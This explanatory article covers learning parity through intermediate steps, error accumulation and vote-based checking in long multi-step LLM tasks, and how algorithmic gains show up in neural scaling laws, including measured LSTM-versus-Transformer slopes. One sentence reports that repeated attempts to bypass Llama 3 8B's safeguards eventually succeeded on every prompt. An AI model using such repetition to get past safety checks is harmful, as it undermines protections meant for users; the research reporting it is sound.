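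These worst-case results concern chains of simple threshold functions, not Transformers. Joshi and colleagues also show that a mixture doesn't always hide the useful information, using parity with noisy answers as an example. In their remedy for the cases where it does, the learner requests small batches of steps, each from a single source, and concentrates on the examples it still gets wrong. A weighted vote of the resulting predictors can then reach any desired accuracy, and the number of examples needed from each source doesn't depend on that accuracy. Developers already filter and standardise the worked solutions they train on, and these results suggest that doing so can make learning easier.

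A learner might also discover the steps through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training strengthens those that earn a reward. How well this works depends on what the reward covers. According to *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), a Transformer can learn all the steps of parity in a single update if each step earns its own reward. But giving these rewards requires knowing the correct value of each step, so this is still a way of supplying the steps to the learner.

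Rewarding only the final answer is more interesting because it requires much less knowledge. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that it can work on a task of following links through a network of points. A very simple Transformer learned to move from point to point without being shown how, as long as the training data had enough examples that take few steps. Without them, learning became infeasible.

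Short examples help because a learner can get them right by chance. If each step offers two choices, blind guessing solves a two-step example one time in four and a twenty-step example about once in a million times. The learner can learn the step from the short examples and then use it in the long ones. If the data contain only long examples, it almost never gets a reward, and the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

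Training can also combine the two approaches. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) considers training on parity examples, some with the intermediate steps and the rest with only the answer, followed by reinforcement learning. The training data still includes written steps, though only in a small share of the examples.

### Is parity really a hard problem?

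Parity can be solved quickly without a neural network, because each example is an equation about which positions belong to the secret set. In the five-bit case, the string 1 0 0 0 0 with answer 1 shows that position 1 is in the set, and 0 1 0 1 0 with answer 0 shows that positions 2 and 4 are either both in it or both out. Five independent equations determine all five positions. The general method is Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations. Kim and Suzuki note that for n bits it needs a number of examples proportional to n and about n³ steps. For 100 bits that is around a million steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

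So parity is exponentially hard only for some kinds of learner. Gaussian elimination stores about n equations of n bits each and compares them. Wen and colleagues' lower bound applies to learners without enough memory to do this. Kim and Suzuki's applies to learners that receive only an average over the examples, and only when the errors in that average are as unhelpful as possible. Kim and Suzuki also cite a proof that suitably designed neural networks can solve parity in polynomial time.

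Gaussian elimination stops working if some of the answers are wrong, because a single false equation can spoil the whole solution. Joshi and colleagues mention that theorists use parity with noise as an example of a problem that is hard to learn from final answers alone. Intermediate steps are more valuable for parity with noise because no fast method is known to replace them.

The idea that intermediate steps make hard functions learnable is also much older than large language models. Joshi and colleagues trace it to work by Rivest and Sloan in 1988.

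### How errors add up over a long task

The second case concerns models that have already learned the steps of a task but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the result. It completes s steps correctly with probability p^s. If we can check only the finished result and have to start again whenever it is wrong, we need p^(−s) attempts on average. With p = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, that is about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps.

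If we can check each step and repeat it when it is wrong, the same task takes s/p steps on average, or about 1,010. Checking every m steps takes s·p^(−m) steps on average, which is between the totals for checking every step and checking only at the end. The table leaves out the work of checking.

| When we check | 1,000-step task | 2,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1,010 | 2,020 |
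| Every 10 steps | 1,106 | 2,211 |
| Every 100 steps | 2,732 | 5,464 |
| Every 500 steps | 152,000 | 304,000 |
| Only at the end | 23 million | 1.1 × 10^12 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of steps it takes in the first four rows, but multiplies it by about 46,000 in the last row. The checks don't have to be very frequent, since checking every 100 steps takes less than three times as many steps in total as checking every step.

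A better model still needs checking, because the average number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the 1,000-step task needs fewer than three attempts on average, but a 10,000-step task needs about 22,000. Making the model ten times more reliable only lets it handle tasks about ten times as long with the same number of attempts.

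These figures come from a simplified model. Long tasks can be easier than the formula implies, because many real tasks can still succeed after a few mistakes and people often notice an error before the end. But other effects can make them harder. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites several studies in which language models did worse on a whole task than their success rates on the separate parts would predict. One suggested cause is that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its earlier output already contains one.

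### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning, using voting because there was no perfect check for each step. Its system, MAKER, sends each step to a language model as a separate request and collects answers until one has k more votes than any other.

The mathematics is that of a gambler who plays until either the gambler or the opponent is k points ahead. If the right answer comes up with probability p, and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

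p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million steps, so a 1,000-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time. The task takes about 3,060 requests, three times as many as it would with a perfect check at every step. Checking only at the end would take thousands of times more requests than voting.

Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. At the same error rate, a million-step task would succeed only about a third of the time with k = 3, but about 99% of the time with k = 4. In general, k has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total compute grows as s ln s, as it does in efficient sorting algorithms.

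This holds only if each request covers a single step. If a request covers m steps, votes count only when whole sequences match, and the compute required includes a factor of about p^(−m). If one request covers the whole task, m equals s and the compute is exponential again. Voting on complete solutions, as some coding systems do, loses most of the benefit on long tasks.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, and the player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. According to an earlier study they cite, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, and their success rate then fell to zero. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take at least 1,048,575 moves.

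They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, after measuring the error rates of several models on a sample of steps. More advanced reasoning models were not reliable enough to justify their higher price. In each request, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers tended to come from confused reasoning. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones.

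With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a single unchecked run would succeed at most about once in 10^455 attempts. Requiring a lead of two votes would have worked about a third of the time.

In the experiment, the cost no longer grows exponentially with the number of moves, but that number still doubles with every added disk, and voting can't change that. As with parity, a few lines of conventional code can solve the puzzle with little compute. Pushkin and Abbé mention that models which fail to write out the moves themselves can write such a program. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say that they chose the puzzle to test how reliably models carry out instructions. Writing a program is plainly the better method for a task that a program can do, but MAKER would be worth its cost on tasks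 whose steps need a language model.

### When the same mistake keeps winning

Voting works because different attempts fail on different steps. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, some steps were harder than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly with these steps. When the system repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, more steps had wrong answers in both of their first two votes.

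Voting lowers accuracy when the right answer to a step is less likely than a particular wrong one. Suppose the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer comes up the other 60%. If an answer must lead by k = 3 votes to win, the right one wins 23% of the time. With k = 10, it wins less than 2% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé found that this happens in practice with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. It takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few moves o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. When each request asked for one move, and an answer was accepted once it led by three votes, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. On the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, its error rate was at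 most 8% on every step tested.

With the same voting rule, GPT-5.2, a stronger model, solved every puzzle at n = 14, none at n = 15 and 96% at n = 16, which shows that length is not the main problem. The model fails a puzzle if it consistently gets even one move wrong, and a longer puzzle may not contain such a move. Success at one length therefore doesn't reliably predict success at the next. The formula p^s can't account for this because it uses the same p for every step.

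Pushkin and Abbé address this by having the model look ahead when the votes disagree. It predicts eight moves instead of one, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the system votes on what these sequences imply for the current move. An error that looks plausible by itself may lead to a contradiction a few moves later. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13. However, if every first vote gave the same wrong answer, the system would accept it without looking ahead.

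The hard moves also differed greatly between models, so a vote among several models might avoid many of the shared mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but don't report testing it. They also didn't test the complete MAKER system, since their version voted without discarding suspicious answers. They doubt that discarding would help when a model is confidently wrong, because such an answer may not look unusual.

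### Tasks without clear or checkable steps

In both puzzles, the researchers gave the model the winning strategy and decided in advance what counts as a step. Most long tasks don't come with either. Someone planning a research project has to work out the steps, and may change them after seeing early results. Meyerson and colleagues claim success only at carrying out a plan, not at coming up with one. They also tried a version in which some model calls propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They call its results on multiplying large numbers promising, but leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into easy steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

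Answers can also be hard to compare. It is easy to check whether two proposed moves in a puzzle are the same, but two paragraphs of legal argument will almost never match word for word. Another model would have to judge whether they say the same thing, and its errors could affect the result.

Even if the answers do match, their agreement is weaker evidence than a direct check of the answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes MAKER's voting as random redundancy, in contrast to methods that establish each step with certainty. A program that applies the rules of the Towers of Hanoi can reject an illegal move however many votes it gets, and a proof checker can reject an invalid line of mathematics. For a judgement such as which of two experiments to run first, there may be no such check, only more opinions, possibly from the same model.

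Some steps also look correct at first and turn out to be wrong only much later. A poorly chosen database may pass every test for months, until the system has more users than it can handle. Dividing such a project into smaller steps doesn't help much, because m in the formula s·p^(−m) is the number of steps between points where an error would show, and that number stays large.

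## How a complexity gain changes a scaling curve

To predict how a lower growth rate would change a scaling curve, we need to know how often problems of each size come up. Nobody has counted them in ordinary text, so we can only assume frequencies, calculate the loss for different solvers and compare the results.

### From problem size to loss

As an illustration, suppose that problems come in different sizes, a solver is allowed C steps on each one, and the loss is the share of problems it fails to finish. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, the solver finishes every problem up to size log₂C. If it takes n^k steps, the solver finishes every problem up to size C^(1/k). Larger problems stay unsolved, so the loss depends on how quickly problems become rarer as size increases.

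Suppose the share of problems larger than n is e^(−λn), which we can call a short tail. Then

- the 2^n solver has a loss of e^(−λ·log₂C) = C^(−λ/ln 2)
- the n^k solver has a loss of exp(−λ·C^(1/k))

The 2^n solver's loss follows a power law in compute, although neither the compute per problem nor the frequency of problems is a power law in n. With λ = 0.069, the share of problems larger than n halves each time n rises by ten, and the 2^n solver needs about a thousand times more compute to raise n by ten. Each thousandfold increase in compute therefore halves the loss, giving a straight line with a slope of −0.1 on a log-log plot. With a million steps per problem, this solver reaches n = 20 and leaves about 25% of the problems unsolved, while an n³ solver reaches n = 100 and leaves about 0.1% unsolved.

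Large problems may also become rare more slowly. If the share larger than n is n^(−a), a long tail, then

- the 2^n solver has a loss of (log₂C)^(−a)
- the n^k solver has a loss of C^(−a/k)

Now the polynomial solver follows the power law, and the exponential solver hardly improves. The table uses a = 0.3 for the long tail, so the share of problems larger than n halves with every tenfold increase in n.

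| Steps per problem | Short tail, 2^n solver | Short tail, n³ solver | Long tail, 2^n solver | Long tail, n³ solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10^6 | 25% | 0.1% | 41% | 25% |
| 10^9 | 13% | about 0 | 36% | 13% |
| 10^12 | 6% | about 0 | 33% | 6% |

An exponential solver on short-tailed problems has practically the same scaling curve as a cubic solver on long-tailed ones. Either could produce a smooth power law with an exponent of 0.1, so measuring one doesn't show whether a move from exponential to polynomial complexity is still possible or has already happened.

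Comparing two solvers on the same problems is more informative. The n³ solver's compute-equivalent gain is C/(log₂C)³, the same as on a single problem. The tail doesn't affect this gain, because the two solvers have equal losses exactly when they can solve problems up to the same size.

Real training differs from this model in several ways. Training compute builds skills that a network uses on many problems, and a partly solved problem can still lower the loss. A new method also seldom helps with every problem. Suppose that, in the short-tailed case, the n³ solver works on only a tenth of the problems of each size. Once C is large, the solver removes nearly a tenth of the loss, and the rest follows the old curve. With a slope of 0.1, lowering the loss by 10% on the old curve takes about 2.9 times as much compute, however large the run. A change from exponential to polynomial complexity would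 then look like a constant-factor reduction in compute.

### Many attempts at each problem

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that a combination of exponentials also produces a power law when language models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The failure rates of the Pythia models on 128 problems did fall this way on each problem. But the average over all problems followed a power law. (The power law is for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which almost equals the failure rate when failures are rare.)

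The hardest problems cause the difference. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts. Without problems whose p is below 0.1, it would be 0.9^k/(k + 1), or about three in ten million. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They also describe a case without this tail of low p values, in which repeated attempts to bypass Llama 3 8B's safeguards eventually succeeded on every prompt and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

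The 2^n solver satisfies their condition. Suppose a problem of size n has n yes-or-no choices, and a model guesses them all before anyone checks the answer. Each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2^(−n). When problem sizes are short-tailed, the share of problems with p below x is x^(λ/ln 2), so b = λ/ln 2, the same exponent as before. If the model could check each choice as it went, the number of guesses would grow only in proportion to n, and the loss would fall exponentially instead of as a power law.

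This also helps with forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b by fitting the distribution of p instead of extending the average curve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about ten times smaller than the usual method's. Equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy.

It was known long before language models that two exponentials can combine to produce a power law. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) recounts the example of a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random. The frequencies of the words it types follow a power law because the probability of each word falls exponentially with its length, while the number of possible words grows exponentially with length.

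### When skills differ in how often they are needed

Unequal frequencies alone can also produce a power law, as in Zhao and Ren's model of common and rare features. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a network's abilities are separate skills, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the k-th most frequently used skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss that remains after the network has learned n skills is proportional to n^(−α).

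To turn this into a scaling law, we need to know how many parameters and training examples each skill requires. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills require a larger dataset, and the exponent for data is α/(α + 1).

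Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity problems, each with its own secret set of three positions out of 100. Problem frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the predicted exponents were 0.4 for model size and about 0.29 for data. Small networks roughly followed both predictions. On each problem, the loss stayed high and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the drops came at different times. All the secret sets were the same size, so the problems differed in frequency but hardly in difficulty.

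The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083, across the six smallest Pythia models they studied, but the next larger model didn't fit the trend. Loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at only one. The quantization model can explain this if predicting one token usually draws on several skills, but that assumption also makes the theory harder to test. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

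In the quantization model, a method that halves the number of parameters per skill shifts the whole curve sideways and leaves its slope unchanged. The slope can change if rarer skills need more parameters. Suppose the k-th skill needs a number of parameters proportional to k^g. N parameters are then enough for about N^(1/(1+g)) skills, and the exponent is α/(1 + g) instead of α. With α = 0.4 and g = 1, the exponent is 0.2. A method that made every skill need the same number of parameters would double the slope, even though it would reduce the parameters needed for any single skill by no more than a constant factor.

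### When language has layers

Sentences are made of phrases, which are made of words. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, imitate this hierarchy with random rules. One of m interchangeable rules replaces each symbol with s smaller symbols, and repeating this over L levels gives an input of d = s^L tokens. The network has to identify the top symbol from this input.

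Here, the design of the network can reduce the number of training examples needed from exponential to polynomial in the input length, d. With two-way branching, eight classes, and eight symbols and rules at each level, there are 8^d possible inputs. Two-layer networks needed to train on a fixed fraction of them. Deep networks needed only about 8d³ examples, because they learned, one level at a time, to represent interchangeable groups of symbols in the same way. For inputs of 16 tokens, that is about 33,000 examples, compared with a fixed fraction of 2.8 × 10^14 for two-layer networks. Depth alone wasn't enough, because deep networks still needed exponentially many examples when training kept their internal representations almost fixed.

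A deep network fails on this task until it has almost enough data and then quickly succeeds, so its curve is S-shaped. The curve is a power law instead when the task is to predict the last token from the ones before it. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, show that a network learns this prediction task in stages, each letting it use one more level of context. In one experiment, each stage cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter, and a Transformer needs 16 times as much data for each further stage. The remaining loss is therefore proportional to D^(−1/2), where D is the amount of data.

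This power law has two equally correct explanations. With ℓ levels, the data required is 16^ℓ and the remaining loss is 4^(−ℓ), both exponential in ℓ. But ℓ levels cover n = 2^ℓ tokens of context, so the data required is also n⁴ and the remaining loss n^(−2), both powers of n. Whether the Transformer's data requirement is exponential therefore depends on whether we measure problem size in levels or tokens, and we can't settle that choice from the curve.

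A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, needed only four times as much data for each stage as for the one before. Its remaining loss fell as D^(−1), twice as steep as the Transformer's. Once the convolutional network learns a rule in one place, it can use it everywhere, while the Transformer must rely on much weaker correlations between distant tokens. To check this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues stopped the network from sharing its filter between positions. The altered network at first kept up with the convolutional one, then slowed to the Transformer's rate.

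Here a design change clearly makes the slope steeper, but the test favoured the convolutional network because its layers exactly matched the levels of the artificial language. Real sentences don't branch so regularly. The 16-token inputs also gave only four stages, which is few for establishing a power law.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) combined layers with unequal frequencies by making some rules much more common than others. In classification, the frequencies determined the slope, and the layers determined how much data the network needed before the power law began. In next-token prediction, the layers determined the slope, and the frequencies affected only the details of the curve. The explanations based on rarity and on structure can therefore both be right, for different tasks.

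### Exponents from the statistics of real text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the scaling exponent for real text from two measurements. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as a model sees more of the preceding tokens. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty above that floor is proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. For tokens n positions apart, the correlation is proportional to n^(−β).

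A model can use a distant token only if it has enough data to detect the correlation. With D training tokens, random noise in the estimated correlation is proportional to D^(−1/2). The correlation exceeds the noise up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)), and putting this distance into the first measurement gives

reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

This is the long-tailed case of the problem-size model, with context length as the size, data in place of compute, a = γ and k = 2β. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes about 20% of the reducible loss. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

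Both predictions agreed with the loss of small Transformers trained on these texts, within fairly wide margins (±0.025 for WikiText). In a more detailed test, Cagnetta and colleagues used γ and β to rescale the loss curves for each context length, and these very different curves fell onto a single one, as the theory predicted.

The prediction is not fully independent of the training runs, because γ is estimated from the losses of trained models. Counting every possible context directly would take far too much text. Other kinds of model, including one based on counts, gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A bigger limitation is that the experiments covered contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. In WikiText, the correlations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens.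 If the theory is right, the slope should change once a model has enough data to use contexts longer than that.

The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context whose correlations it can detect. A method that only counts how often each exact context occurs can't do this, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. In the problem-size model, such a method is an exponential solver with a long tail, and its loss falls as (log D)^(−γ). With the TinyStories value of γ, going from 10^6 to 10^12 tokens would remove 20% of its reducible loss, compared with 92% under the Transformer's exponent. On this reasoning, language modelling has already had at least one large complexity gain, when networks that find structure replaced tables of counts.

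Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may share one scaling exponent and differ only in a constant factor. If so, most new architectures would only shift the curve sideways. A steeper slope would require a method that finds structure before the pairwise correlations become detectable, as the convolutional network did on the artificial language. They think such methods may exist for real text but know of none.

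In another theory, the exponent depends little on the text. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, trained a one-layer network to predict which output a fixed network ranks highest. The right answer is always certain, so the trained network can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger and its predictions more confident. Under plain gradient descent, the weights grow as the cube root of the number of steps, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the weights. After tuning, seven training methods all reached an exponent of about 1/3 for data, although nothing in the data followed a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* likewise found power laws in networks trained on random walks with no explicit power law in the data.

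Lee and colleagues point out that 1/3 is close to the exponents measured for some large language models. It is well above the exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, but those come from runs limited only by the amount of text, while the one-third law assumes that training uses each example once. The disagreement matters for complexity gains because, if most of a model's remaining loss comes from predictions that are right but not yet confident enough, an algorithm that solves larger problems would hardly change the slope.

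### Four ways a gain can appear

These models suggest four changes to look for when a new method replaces an old one:

| Change in the curve | Compute-equivalent gain | A change of solver that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel shift | Constant | The same growth rate with a smaller constant factor |
| Steeper slope | Grows as a fixed power of C | From n³ to n² on long-tailed problems |
| Different shape | Grows almost in proportion to C | From 2^n to n³ |
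| Plateau removed | Grows without limit as the old method nears its plateau | A method that can use context the old one had to ignore |

The causes are only examples, because different changes of solver can have the same effect on the curve. Going from n³ to n² on problems with a = 0.3 raises the slope from 0.10 to 0.15. Going from 2^n to 1.5^n on short-tailed problems raises it from 0.10 to 0.17, although the compute required still grows exponentially. A steeper slope therefore doesn't show that the compute required has become polynomial. It can also become polynomial while the curve only shifts in parallel, as happened with the solver that worked on a tenth of the problems.

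The most distinctive sign of a complexity gain would be a change in the curve's shape. In the short-tailed case, the n³ solver's curve bends downwards, and its slope steepens from 0.23 at a thousand steps to 2.3 at a million. But the bend is visible only if the new method works on nearly all the problems that make up the loss. Other improvements can also bend the curve. Gundlach and colleagues mention work in which discarding the right training data made the loss fall exponentially.

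Plateaus have more ordinary causes, such as a limit on how much text a model can process at once. In the TinyStories and WikiText experiments, the theory predicts that a model stops following the power law when it has enough data to use its whole context window. Extending the window removes that plateau, even if each additional token remains as hard to use.

### Calculating the gain from two fitted curves

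If both methods follow a power law with the same irreducible loss E, we can calculate the gain at any scale. Let the old method's loss be E + A·C^(−α) and the new method's be E + A′·C^(−α′). The new method should match the old one while using only C/f(C), so

A·C^(−α) = A′·(C/f)^(−α′)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

When the two exponents are equal, the gain is a constant, (A/A′)^(1/α). When the new exponent is larger, the gain grows as C raised to a power between 0 and 1. When the new exponent is smaller, the gain shrinks as runs get larger, and the new method eventually becomes worse than the old one.

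For the steeper improvement in the first table of gains, α/α′ is 3/4, so f grows as C^(1/4), which means it increases tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. In that example, A is 64 and A′ is about 144.

It may seem odd that the better method has the larger constant. A and A′ are the reducible losses that the fitted lines would give at a single FLOP, far below any real run, and a steeper line starts higher. The lines cross where f = 1, at

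C = (A′/A)^(1/(α′ − α))

which gives the crossing at about 10^14 FLOP in the example. Below that, f is less than one. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but would improve large ones. Researchers who test only small models would probably discard them.

The same formula applies to the problem-size model when both solvers take a polynomial number of steps. If the number of steps falls from n³ to n² on long-tailed problems, α/α′ is 2/3 and the gain is C^(1/3), whatever the value of a. If it falls from 2^n to n³, the gain grows much faster, roughly as C^0.78 when C is near a million steps, and the power approaches 1 as C rises. Two power laws would produce the same growth as C^0.78 if the new exponent were about 4.6 times the old one.

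The formula no longer holds if the methods have different floors. Suppose the old method's floor in the example were 0.5 above the new one's. The new method would reach the old floor with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The old method could not match larger runs with any amount of compute, so f is undefined beyond that point. If the new method has the higher floor, it cannot match sufficiently large runs of the old one.

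Even when the floors are equal, small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimated gain. With α′ near 0.1, the formula raises A/A′ to about the tenth power, so a 5% error in that ratio changes the gain by a factor of about 1.6. Even with an accurate comparison of the two methods at 10^16 FLOP, lowering the new exponent from 0.100 to 0.095 would reduce the gain at 10^24 FLOP from about 300 to about 140.

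## From recurrent networks to Transformers: a measured change of slope

Researchers have measured few changes of slope in real language models. The best-documented one is between the Transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models until about 2017.

### How each network uses earlier text

An LSTM is a recurrent network: it reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers forward as its memory. At each token, gates control how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new token to store, and how much of the memory to use for the next prediction. If a story names a character's home town and refers to it again 500 tokens later, the network has to keep the name through 500 memory updates, while using the same memory for everything else it retains from the text.

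A Transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its context window. To predict the next token, it compares the current position with the earlier ones and combines their records, giving more weight to those that match best. Researchers call this attention. It lets the model retrieve the name of the town in one step, however far back in the window the name appeared.

The drawback of attention is that it makes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens, whereas an LSTM makes n updates. The move to Transformers therefore raised the asymptotic complexity from linear to quadratic in the length of the text. If Transformers nevertheless have the steeper scaling line, it must be because they make better use of the text.

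Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues saw this difference in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), when they trained both designs on the same web text with 1,024-token contexts. At the same number of parameters, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones. This comparison holds parameters fixed instead of compute, so it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain. It does fit the theory that loss falls as a model learns to use more distant tokens.

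### Measuring the two slopes

Ho and colleagues estimated from published results that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of small models on C4, a large collection of web text. The first was a modern Transformer. The second was an older-style Transformer, in which they reversed four changes made since 2017. The third was a single-layer LSTM, with settings mostly from a 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million.

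This comparison is fair only if each design has a suitable learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For each family, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight rates at each of eleven model widths and fitted a curve to choose the rate for every size. They then fitted a scaling law to the best losses at 10^16 FLOP and above, with the irreducible loss fixed at 1.9.

| Model | Exponent α | Coefficient A | Extra compute to halve reducible loss |
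|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | about 1,700× |
| Older-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | about 2,400× |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | about 31,000× |

With these values, the gain formula gives a modern Transformer gain over the LSTM that grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The modern Transformer's gain over the older-style Transformer grows only as C^0.04. The next table gives the gain over the LSTM under both conventions.

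| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the Transformer uses this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^19 | 49 | 220 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 |

The two lines would cross near 10^13 FLOP, with the LSTM ahead below that. The smallest runs in the fit used a thousand times more compute than this, so the crossing is not evidence that very small LSTMs are better than very small Transformers.

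Most of the table is also an extrapolation in the other direction. The models trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so by the 6ND rule the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP and the largest Transformer run about twice that. Each line is fitted to little more than a tenfold range of compute. Even the 29-fold gain at a reducible loss of 2.5 seems to go beyond the LSTM data, since on the fitted line an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss.

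Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from recurrent networks to Transformers brought a gain of about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. Ho and colleagues had attributed 60× to the same transition, and another group had estimated 20–50× at around 10^19 FLOP. These figures agree fairly well, but they don't cover the scale of later models.

### Small improvements that don't multiply

The rest of the 22,000× might have come from many smaller improvements. To check, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one component of a model to measure its contribution. They compared the compute that each version of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

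The largest gain, 1.87×, came from a newer way of normalizing the values inside the network, which keeps them in a manageable range. A better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, gave 1.67×. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function, which sets how a unit responds to its input, gave 1.17×. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.

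The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the estimates for the four changes since 2017 predicts a 3.55× gain, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× more efficient than the older-style one. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The suggested explanation is that components work best with others they are suited to. A modern car with a Model T engine might perform worse than the Model T did, which would make the modern engine look more important than it is.

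Part of the mismatch arises because the separate estimates came from individual training runs, while the combined ones came from the fitted lines. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves for the combined gains too, the four recent changes gave 2.7× and the whole step gave 5.9×. The 2.7× figure is much closer to the 3.55× implied by the separate estimates than the 1.33× from the fitted lines was. By either method, these improvements are far too small to explain a gain in the thousands.

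### Reconstructing the progress up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues therefore extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and combined the result with other estimates:

| Source of gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to a Transformer sized by the rule of 2020 | 352× |
| Revised rule for dividing compute between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6× |
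| Total | about 3,360× |

The last factor includes a 2× gain, taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Because the factors multiply, we compare their shares using logarithms. By this measure, the first factor makes up 72% of the total gain, and the two scale-dependent factors together make up 88%. The November 2025 version of the paper gave a total of 6,930× and a combined share of 91%, and early commentary uses those figures.

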